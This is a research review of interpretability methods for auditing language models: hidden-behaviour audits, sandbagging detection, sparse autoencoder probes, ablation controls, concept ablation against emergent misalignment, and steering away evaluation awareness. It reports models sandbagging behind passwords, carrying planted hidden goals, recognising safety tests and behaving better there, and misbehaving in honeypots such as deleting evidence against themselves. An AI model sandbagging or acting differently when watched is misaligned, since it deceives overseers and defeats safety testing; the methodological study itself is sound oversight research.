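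Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour is easy to spot because it shows up in the activations as a topic unrelated to the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something already in the prompt, and the tools rarely show how it leads to the behaviour. But the task was to explain a known behaviour, so the result doesn't directly measure how well the tools would find an unknown one.

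### One implementation or a whole class of tools

The concealment training used only black-box attacks, which should have given white-box tools an advantage. A reader of the *AuditBench* announcement therefore considered the tools' weak results a serious setback for this use of interpretability. Another reader replied that the results count mainly against existing tools, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible.

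Later work on honesty steering supports the reply. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave the investigator a different version of the tool and tested it on the document-trained models. The investigator succeeded in 83–91% of audits with the new version, compared with 42–44% without steering and 35–39% with the original version. The new version worked about as well as text completion with the auxiliary model on the same kind of target.

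The new tool computes its vector from different examples and changes only the activations that fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. Herbster and colleagues credit both changes but did not report separate AuditBench results for each. They also left out the transcript-trained models, on which most other tools did poorly. Even so, the original 22.3% applies to one way of steering, not to honesty steering in general.

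### Audits that include innocent models

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the agent is told this. The agent also gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, so the success rate doesn't measure false accusations. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) shows how common these can be. An auditor read answers from an ordinary Llama 70B model with no planted behaviour. It concluded that nothing was hidden only 8% of the time when the prompt forbade the model to deny having goals, and about half the time under two other prompts. Its usual accusation was that the model was trying to maximise user engagement.

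That accusation resembles one of AuditBench's 14 behaviours, a secret wish for users to become emotionally attached. Some of the 35.5% might therefore come from guesses that an agent would make about any model. Szablewski and colleagues estimated a similar error by scoring the results for each behaviour against the criteria for the others. Sheshadri and colleagues could do the same with their existing guesses by counting how often the ten guesses about one model match a behaviour planted only in another.

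*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included benign models in its study of sandbagging, which means hiding an ability by doing badly on a test. One team trained two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and three benign models to have distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team, which didn't know which was which, had 160 person-hours to examine all five. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three benign models, for a score of one out of five. Without the benign models, the score would have been one out of two.

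The second team never tried sparse autoencoders during the game, so Taylor and colleagues had to judge their usefulness afterwards, when everyone knew the answers. They warn that success under those conditions is weak evidence that the tool would have changed the outcome. People who know which model is sandbagging can choose settings that expose it and recognise clues they would otherwise have missed. An AI investigator can repeat an audit with one tool removed because it starts each audit with no memory of the last, but human auditors can't forget the answers. Measuring a tool's contribution to human audits would therefore take several new teams, some with the tool and some without.

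## Sparse autoencoders against simple classifiers

An audit tests the investigator along with the tools, so a poor result for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in auditing may only mean that the agent used them badly. Detecting a known concept in a model's activations is a narrower task that tests SAEs more directly. A linear probe already does this with little compute, so it is the natural baseline.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 datasets. Each dataset consists of texts with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a text contains the phrase "living room". The researchers ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and recorded its activations h at the last token, by which point the model had processed the whole text.

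An ordinary probe fits a logistic regression to h. For the SAE version, the researchers encode h as features f, compare each feature's average value on the positive and negative training examples, keep the 16 or 128 features that differ most, and fit a logistic regression to those.

The encoder computes f from h, so f contains no information that h lacks. An SAE can help only by making the right pattern easier to find. If one feature already stands for living rooms, a few examples may be enough to pick it out, while an ordinary probe has to fit thousands of weights. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected SAEs to be most useful when the training data were scarce or poor.

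### Adding an SAE to a set of ordinary methods

Their main test, the "quiver of arrows", treats each method a practitioner has as an arrow and measures whether adding another improves the results. They started with five methods, each with ten settings: logistic regression, regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For every dataset, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data held back from training, then measured its score on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the available methods and repeated the selection.

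The score is the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose the best ordinary method scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The SAE probe is selected for its higher validation score, so adding it to the quiver lowers the test AUC by 0.02. Selecting by test score would have hidden this loss and, with many SAEs to choose from, favored probes that did well on the test set by chance.

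With up to 1,024 training examples, the selection picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Scores on the other 99 datasets could not change, so the drop came from those 14. The table shows the harder conditions.

| Condition | How the researchers created it | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver with and without SAEs | No meaningful improvement |
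| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver with and without SAEs | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe worse |
| Changed inputs | Eight datasets with test texts translated or otherwise altered | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe worse |

The last two conditions use a direct comparison because the validation data would skew the selection. In one condition, the validation data contain the same wrong labels as the training data, and in the other they lack the change that appears in the test data.

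The quiver test is a leave-one-out ablation of a toolkit, so a good method that duplicates another would score zero. Redundancy doesn't explain the whole result, though, because SAE probes also had lower average scores than logistic regression in direct comparisons under every condition. The first three conditions gave similar results on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and Kantamneni and colleagues chose the SAE in such ties. This counted against SAEs, because a practitioner could have chosen another method, and having an SAE available would not have hurt their results in those cases. However, the researchers also chose the SAEs' general settings partly by looking at test scores, which gave SAEs a small advantage.

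The living-room dataset shows one way an SAE can fail. A single feature separated the English texts with an AUC of 0.99 but scored only 0.64 on French translations. The feature did not respond to the French phrase, so it represented the English wording more than the concept.

### Findings that a better baseline overturned

Kantamneni and colleagues at first thought they had found three uses for SAEs. In each case, they then built a better ordinary baseline and withdrew most of the claim.

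The first case was finding errors in CoLA, a standard dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature was active on ungrammatical sentences, including some wrongly labelled "grammatical", such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." The researchers found the same kind of mistake, including the tobacco sentence, by listing the sentences on which an ordinary logistic regression disagreed most strongly with the labels.

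Part of this finding held up. Three language models relabelled 1,000 of the sentences by vote, and the result differed from the original label for 25% of them. On these disputed sentences, the single feature matched the vote more often than a probe with 128 features, which matched it considerably more often than logistic regression. However, this comparison favours weak classifiers. There are only two labels, so matching the vote on a disputed sentence means getting the original label wrong, and random guessing would do that half the time. All three classifiers had about the same accuracy on the full set, so the feature's advantage on disputed sentences must come with more errors on the rest.

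The second use was spotting shortcuts. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, one feature reached an AUC of 0.82 although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. This happened because of a flaw in the data, in which the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues then ran the ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

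They made that check when they already knew the answer, as Taylor and colleagues did in their sandbagging audit. The check shows that the ordinary classifier contained the clue, but not that anybody would have looked for it there. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs have a practical advantage, because public websites already describe many features. An SAE can also show several separate clues, while one classifier combines them into a single score.

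The third use was detecting concepts spread over a whole text. Bricken and colleagues had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones when both used every token. They took each SAE feature's highest value anywhere in the text, a method called max-pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues did the same and at first saw a large improvement.

| Comparison | Datasets on which the SAE probe wins |
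|---|---|
| SAE probe and ordinary probe both use the last token | 2.2% |
| SAE probe uses all tokens, ordinary probe uses the last | 19.6% |
| Each side chooses between the last token and all tokens | 8.7% |

The second row changes two things at once, the SAE and the amount of text that the classifier sees. For the third row, the researchers built an ordinary probe that also uses the whole text. It computes

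score = Σₜ aₜ (hₜ · v), with aₜ = exp(hₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(hₛ · q)

where hₜ is the vector of activations at token t. The probe learns two directions. The direction v measures how much each token suggests the concept, and q determines the token's weight aₜ in the average. This is attention pooling, named after the similar operation inside language models. For detecting hate speech, it raised the ordinary probe's AUC from 0.722 to 0.812, and no other method they tried on that dataset scored above 0.788.

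Kantamneni and colleagues say they used 60 random datasets for this comparison, but their results list 46, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of those. The better baseline reduced the SAEs' wins from nine to four. This shows that the 19.6% was inflated, but the counts are too small to estimate precisely how often SAEs win.

Bricken and colleagues did give their ordinary baseline access to all tokens, by max-pooling each entry of h. They pooled the SAE features in the same way, but max-pooling suits only the SAE. The highest value of an SAE feature indicates how strongly a concept appeared anywhere in the text, whereas a single entry of h usually has no clear meaning, so its highest value is of little use. Applying the same procedure to both methods therefore doesn't mean that both received equal effort. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that researchers should put as much work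 into improving the baseline as into improving the SAE, which is also the lesson of Melis and colleagues' work on tuning.

### Studies in which SAE classifiers win

Bricken and colleagues used one artificial dataset about biological weapons. It may be one of the few on which SAEs really are better, but Kantamneni and colleagues could not check because they had no access to it.

Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE features outperformed an ordinary baseline on several safety-related datasets. They pooled the SAE features over all tokens, converted each feature to on or off, and used all of them instead of only the best few. Their baseline used only the last token, so it had the same handicap as the baseline in the second row of the table. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the on-off conversion in their own setup and found that it made SAE probes worse.

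*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 138 studies, warns against attributing the whole disagreement to the missing baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues' experiment shows that the baseline matters in their setup, but the two projects also differed in their models, data, choice of features and classifiers, and any of these could contribute. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend fixing the model, layer, data, number of labels and tuning effort, then varying the other choices. An easy first step would be to run the attention-pooled probe on Gallifant and colleagues' datasets. If the SAE still outperformed the probe, the baseline could not be the full explanation.

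Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned ordinary probe when a developer can already name and label the concept. They consider an SAE more attractive when researchers want one set of features for many questions, or don't yet know what to look for. The quiver test can't measure how useful an SAE is in that last case, because every dataset in it begins with a labelled concept.

### SAEs with random parts

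An ordinary probe is a rival to the SAE. A placebo control would instead keep the SAE's form and remove what it has learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three approximations to such a placebo. Every SAE feature has an encoder direction, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction, which the feature contributes to the reconstruction. The three versions restrict one or the other:

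- **Random decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Random encoder:** the encoder directions keep their random starting values. The decoder and the thresholds for activation still learn.
- **Nearly random decoder:** both parts learn, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

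Korznikov and colleagues trained these versions and an ordinary SAE on the same 500 million tokens and compared them on common measures of SAE quality. Variance explained measures the accuracy of the reconstruction. Probing measures how well the best one or five features detect a concept, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing test might swap some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The table gives averages over three seeds for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B.

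| | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

A fourth measure tests whether features are interpretable. One language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the version with a nearly random decoder scored 0.88.

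Korznikov and colleagues report that their random baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the 0.69 comes from the random decoder and the 0.73 from the nearly random one. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The random decoder is 17 points behind on editing, and the nearly random one is 13 points behind on five-feature probing. Picking the best baseline for each measure makes the random baselines look stronger than any one of them is.

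The small gaps are also uncertain. With three seeds each, the difference of 0.029 in one-feature probing has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.08, which includes both no difference and a substantial one. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on variance explained.

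### What a tie proves

If an SAE with random parts gets nearly the same score as a trained one, a high score can't prove that the trained SAE has found the concepts the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues draw this conclusion and present their work as a criticism of the measures rather than a judgment of SAEs. A tie doesn't prove that the trained features are meaningless either, because a crude measure can give a good SAE and a bad one the same score.

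The placebos are also only partly random. Probing and the interpretability test depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen, so the random decoder is a weak placebo for those two measures.

The nearly random decoder can still learn a great deal when each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random start having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given concept's direction is around 10⁻³¹⁶, but a direction that stays within the limit can still reach a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to its start. Two random directions in this space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers the possible cosine with a perpendicular concept to 0.31. One-feature probing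 then fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681, which supports Korznikov and colleagues' view that these measures don't require closely aligned features.

The random encoder is a better control for probing, since the directions that activate its features are never trained. It still scored 0.638 with one feature. Each SAE in the test had 73,728 features, and the researchers used labelled examples to choose the best one. With so many candidates, some random directions will correlate with almost any concept, so part of every SAE's probing score comes from its number of features.

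Korznikov and colleagues' more direct evidence comes from artificial activations, which they made by mixing 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space. Some features were much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well and still learn mostly wrong features, at least when the features are this crowded.

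### How reliable the benchmarks are

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is meaningful. For one-feature probing on the usual five datasets, the threshold is 0.035, larger than the 0.029 gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and their random decoder. A version of this measure built on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets has a threshold of only 0.004.

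Chanin also tried two controls on a trained SAE. One shuffled the decoder directions, so each feature contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The other replaced all the weights with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep the same number of features active. Probing here used five features.

| | Probing, usual datasets | Probing, 113 datasets | Interpretability | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
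| Trained SAE | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Fully random | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

The shuffled SAE matches the original on the first three measures because none of them uses the decoder. An SAE could therefore pass all three and still be useless for changing a model's behaviour. The fully random SAE is clearly worse on all four, so training does improve what these measures detect. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' results, since each of their versions kept at least one trainable part.

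Two other common measures also did badly. Both involve deleting features and checking the effect on a classifier. One tests whether this removes a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession, and the other tests whether it damages the classifier for one category without affecting the rest. At some settings, both scores fell as the SAE was trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, the first measure ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends abandoning both measures.

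Probing did better on the artificial data. For concepts at least partly within an SAE's capacity, probing scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with how closely the SAE's features matched the true ones. The version with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure overall, but even with it, close variants of one design were hard to tell apart. When the usual one-feature test was used to compare four variants, a different one scored best for each of three training seeds.

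A random SAE gets a five-feature probing score of 0.74, so a trained SAE's score can look far better than guessing even if training added nothing. Researchers who report such a score should also report a random SAE's score, to show how much training added, and a well-tuned ordinary probe's score, to show whether a practitioner needs the SAE for that task.

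## Removing parts inside the model

The two measures that Chanin rejected involve deleting features. Researchers also delete whole layers and other internal parts to find out what each one does. They have to replace whatever they delete with other numbers, and those numbers also affect the result.

### What to put in place of the missing part

Let A(x) be the output of a component A when the model reads the text x. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares several replacement values for A(x). The table describes four of them. The last column gives the damage from the optimal value as a share of the damage from the value in that row, for the median component.

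| Replacement | Value written in place of A(x) | Damage from the optimal value as a share of damage from this one |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% |
| Mean | The average of A over many texts | 33.0% |
| Resampled | The output of A for another text, picked at random | 17.7% |
| Optimal | The constant a* that does the least damage | 100% |

The optimal value is

a* = argminₐ E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

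where X is a random text from the task, M(X) is the model's normal prediction and M(X, a) is its prediction with a in place of A(X). The loss L measures how far apart the two predictions are, and E is the average over texts. No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it step by step to reduce the loss.

Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which it completes with "John". Replacing a component's value can delete information that later parts of the model use, such as which name appeared only once. It can also mislead those parts, which they call spoofing. A value resampled from a sentence about Tom may point later layers to Tom, and a zero may be a value that the component never normally produces.

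None of the four values depends on the current text, so all four delete the same information. Any extra damage from zeros, means or resampled values must therefore come from spoofing. For the median component, spoofing accounted for at least 89% of the damage from zeros and 67% of the damage from means. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This shift is sometimes harmless, but it can activate pathways the network does not otherwise use.

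The choice of replacement value also changes which components look important. To get a reference ranking, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which leaves most other information intact. That ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from optimal values, about 0.83 with those from means and resampled values, and only 0.59 with the one from zeros.

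A researcher who uses mean or resampled values instead of zeros still has to choose the texts those values come from. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out that these replacements remove only the information that varies across the texts. Suppose a component signals that a request is harmful. If every text is a harmful request, the mean still contains that signal, so the component will look useless. Mixing harmful and harmless requests would avoid this.

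Sometimes the choice of replacement value hardly matters. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five important components from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by 40.6% when they were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with means. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests that this can happen because average activations are close to zero. That was the case in five of seven model families, where the damage from zeros and from means had a correlation of about 0.99. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.54.

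The choice of replacement value matters more when researchers test a circuit, a small set of components that they think produces a behaviour, because they keep the circuit and replace the rest of the model. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), when researchers removed a set of components, the results differed by at most seven points across replacement values. When they kept only those components, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Li and Janson found that a circuit other researchers had worked out by hand for the "Mary and John" task was close to the best possible for its size when they used optimal values. With the other values, smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower than the handmade one.

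### Five attention heads in GPT-2

An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, replaced each head's output with zeros, one head at a time, while the model did a copying task. The model read four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, then had to supply the fourth.

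Huang found that some existing code for this experiment removed a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. The outputs of a layer's 12 heads sit side by side until a final step mixes them, and the code set a twelfth of the numbers to zero after the mixing. Huang's corrected version makes the change before the mixing. The scores from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty code ran normally and produced a plausible ranking, so a researcher could easily have published the ranking. Huang's program now checks before each experiment that it changes only the chosen head's numbers.

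The performance measure can also mislead. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying problems right, but none of the sums that Huang used as a comparison task. Accuracy can't fall below zero (a floor effect), so if Huang had measured accuracy, removing a head could have lowered the score only on copying, and every head that mattered for copying would have looked specific to it. Near 100%, accuracy can also hide damage, because a model may become much less confident and still give the same answer. Huang instead used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases. A safety test could similarly measure the probability of refusing, since a model that refuses all 50 requests may still do so after losing a component that supports refusal.

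Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying problems and tested them on another 100. On the new problems, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. For a typical problem, that lowers the word's probability from about 44% to 29%.

Removing any head might do some damage, so Huang compared the five with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which had an average effect of 0.029. Four of the five are in the first two layers, and everything later in the model depends on those layers, so Huang also drew 1,000 layer-matched sets, each with the same number of other heads from each layer. These had an average effect of 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets had as large an effect as the chosen five.

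The five heads clearly matter for copying, but they may matter for other tasks too. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of correct sums by about 0.27, two-thirds of the effect on copying. The two effects differed by 0.139, and about 8% of random sets of heads had a difference at least that large. In a larger run with 500 problems per task, the difference shrank to 0.056, and 27% of random sets had a difference at least that large. The evidence therefore doesn't support calling these GPT-2's copying heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the five chosen heads did pass the comparison with random sets.

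However, addition is a weak comparison task because GPT-2 can't add. The heads might only have helped it predict a number after the equals sign. A task the model can do would test specificity better. Huang also used only zero ablation, and in the study of syntactic agreement, GPT-2 was the model for which the results of zero and mean ablation differed most.

Random controls can change a conclusion even when the chosen parts look important. In that study, accuracy fell by 7.88% when the 1% of units most involved in grammar were replaced with their means, but it also fell by 5.82% when random units were replaced.

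Comparing chosen heads with a single random set may not be enough. Kadir and Sonntag (2026, *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*) studied sets of 100 heads that attend to the relevant part of an image in a model that reads images and text. Stopping the two best sets from attending to the image lowered the probability of the right answer by about 12 points, far more than with any of 250 layer-matched sets. They then forced the heads to attend to a given part of the image and measured how far the model's answer followed. On a scale from −1 to 1, single random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, and no chosen set did significantly better than its random ones. Two earlier projects had each used a single random set, which could have made almost any result look good or bad.

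### Changes of the same size

Layer-matching controls for the place of a removal but not for its size. Huang's five heads might simply have larger outputs than their neighbours, so replacing them with zeros would change the model's activations more. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, controlled for both place and size in a model that classifies images. Replacing a block's output x with its mean x̄ adds the difference

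Δ = x̄ − x

to the model's activations. Their control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. The change has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. This makes it a placebo for the removal.

MambaVision-T, the smallest version tested, has six attention blocks and six Mamba blocks, which process the parts of an image in sequence. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points on 50,000 images.

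| Removed | Real removal | Shuffled control | Sum of removing each block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most damaging single block | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.13 |
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.90 | 1.80 | 1.06 |
| All six attention blocks | 20.58 | 7.81 | 2.96 |

An ordinary ablation would rank the block in the top row as the most important in the model. But the shuffled change did at least as much damage, so the ranking probably reflects the block's sensitive position in the network rather than what it computes. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the damage from real and shuffled changes differed by only 0.016 points. The 90% interval for the extra damage from real removals was −0.044 to 0.016.

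Kousar and Zia checked that their test can detect a difference by running it on two other image models. Some real removals did more damage than the shuffled changes, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 in Swin-T. The contrast with MambaVision-T is partly due to a sort of floor effect, since removing a block there does only 0.34 points of damage on average, compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small and 1.66 in Swin-T. The share of the total damage that depends on what the blocks compute is about the same in MambaVision-T as in Swin-T.

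A shuffled change can also be more disruptive than the real one, like the sham prompt in Ming's simulation. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffling lowered the score by 10.1 points, while the real removal lowered it by 1.4. Shuffling may put large numbers where the network normally has small ones. Kousar and Zia therefore tried a second control that keeps each number in place but flips the sign of about half of them. This control led to the same conclusion about single blocks in MambaVision-T.

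Removing all six attention blocks together lowers performance seven times as much as the single removals added together, and 12.8 points more than the shuffled control. The blocks' computations do matter, but when one block is missing, the others largely make up for it. A leave-one-out ablation therefore misses most of their contribution, as it does with overlapping safety modules.

### Blocking a concept during training

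Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes part of a model's activations during training. One use is to prevent emergent misalignment, for example when a model learns to write insecure code. A developer first finds directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept. Training then removes the component of the activations along each direction v, as abliteration does with α = 1. Once training ends, the model runs without the removal. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in one model and sixfold in another.

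Setting the component along v to zero raises the same problem as zeros in GPT-2. Casademunt, the first author of the 2025 paper on CAFT, agreed in an online discussion that zero is an arbitrary choice. Any constant would prevent the model from using the direction to carry information. But the choice of constant can still matter, because CAFT does two things at once:

- **It changes the activations.** If the change already pushes the model towards misbehaviour, training has less reason to teach that behaviour. Inoculation prompting is supposed to work in a similar way.
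- **It blocks gradients.** Gradients are the signals that determine how training adjusts each weight. None can pass through the removed direction, so training can't teach earlier layers to make use of it.

Casademunt and colleagues separated these effects with two variants. One subtracts the same amount from the activations but treats it as a constant, which lets the gradients through. The other leaves the activations unchanged and blocks the gradients. With ordinary fine-tuning and full CAFT, the variants form a factorial design.

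| Version | Activations | Gradients | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Unchanged | Not blocked | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Activations only | Changed | Not blocked | Slightly less effective than CAFT | No reduction |
| Gradients only | Unchanged | Blocked | Did not work | Most of CAFT's reduction |
| Full CAFT | Changed | Blocked | Large reduction | Large reduction |

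CAFT therefore seems to work for different reasons in the two models, and an experiment on only one of them would have given a clear but incomplete explanation. In a follow-up, Casademunt replaced the removal with a constant push along the directions throughout training. Model A became less misaligned when the push had the same sign as CAFT's average change, while Model B became less misaligned when it had the opposite sign. In both cases, the push had to be three to five times as large as the average change to recover nearly the full effect. So setting the component to zero may push one model towards misalignment during training and the other away from it.

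Casademunt could not fully explain why blocking gradients worked in only one model. One suggestion is that Model A could still learn to use other misaligned directions. Replacing the component with its mean instead of zero would be a useful test, because it would block the same gradients without shifting the average activation.

CAFT also needs a random control, since any interference with training might weaken what the model learns. Drake and Eberstadt removed a single direction associated with a misaligned persona while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, but only to 4.4% when they removed a random direction instead. Both versions wrote insecure code at similar rates (8.0% and 10.4%), so the lower rate of misaligned answers doesn't seem to come from a general failure to learn. They trained each version only once.

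*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a larger effect that is harder to interpret. Nadaf computed a few directions that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one and removed them while training a smaller Qwen model on bad advice. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the random directions probably contained much less of the model's activations, and Nadaf did not run a control that removed an equal amount.

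The model's score for giving the bad advice it was trained on also fell, from 0.902 to zero. The model may have learned from the training data without developing the broader misalignment, or it may not have learned from the data at all. We can't tell which from the score, because it comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result. Removing the directions only after training eliminated 36% of the misalignment, so they matter more while the model is learning the behaviour than afterwards.

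Removing a direction is also different from pushing against it. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while pushing its activations away from the misaligned persona. The share of misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%, with an increase in all three training runs, whereas random pushes of the same size did not raise it. The model apparently learned to compensate for the push and kept compensating after the push ended. A developer who plans to use CAFT should therefore first measure the average component along v to find out which way setting it to zero will push the model.

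## Steering a model away from knowing it is tested

Evaluators also push a model's activations along a direction to check whether it behaves well only because it has recognised a safety test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the term "evaluation awareness" for when a model recognises an evaluation and changes its behaviour as a result. A perfect score could then mean that the model is safe, or only that it recognised the test.

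Models carry information about whether they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B could separate test prompts from real-world ones and classified current safety tests as tests. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that this internal distinction grows with size across 15 models. Some models also seem to act on it. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes a test in which Kimi K2.6 recognised the scenario and adjusted its responses 60% of the time, compared with 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

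The ideal baseline would be the same model in the same scenario without any suspicion of a test. Evaluators can approach this by making the scenario more realistic. For example, UK AISI has built software that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Evaluators can also suppress the suspicion inside the model by finding a steering vector v that seems to represent "this is a test" and subtracting αv from the activations at every token. Abliteration removes only as much of v as the text produced, but this method subtracts a fixed amount, even where the model had no suspicion. If misbehaviour rises, the evaluator infers that the suspicion was holding it back, though this inference needs a control vector, as with other steering.

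### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ten random features

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model, describes such an experiment. It used 100 artificial "honeypot" scenarios, in which the model could benefit from doing something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. More than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved in none of the scenarios.

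Anthropic chose 14 directions that might represent this awareness:

- **Four SAE features** had become more active on misalignment tests during training. Their labels include "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety".
- **Six more SAE features** came from less systematic searches, such as looking at what was active when the model mentioned a test. One has the label "living in a simulation or dream".
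- **Four contrastive vectors** came from pairs of prompts. Anthropic recorded the activations at the last token of "The following is a fictional scenario." and subtracted those for the same sentence with "real".

As a control, Anthropic also steered with ten SAE features picked at random. The researchers adjusted the steering strength by trial and error to get large effects without incoherent answers, and excluded any garbled transcripts.

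| | Voiced test awareness | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unsteered | Over 80% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, 14 chosen directions | Significantly lower with every direction | Up to 8–9%, mostly 0–5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, ten random features | Smaller reductions | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered | Lower than Sonnet 4.5's | About 11% |

The random features are good evidence that not all strong steering makes Sonnet 4.5 misbehave. For example, if six of the 24 directions raised the misbehaviour rate and the labels made no difference, all six would be among the 14 chosen directions only about 2% of the time. But the control tests only ten directions, and sampling more responses from each doesn't change that. Even if a quarter of all SAE features could cause misbehaviour, a random ten would miss them all about 6% of the time.

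The control is also a better match for the SAE features than for the contrastive vectors. Anthropic gave the random features the same length as the chosen ones, but left the contrastive vectors with different lengths. A contrastive vector could therefore have a larger effect just because it is longer.

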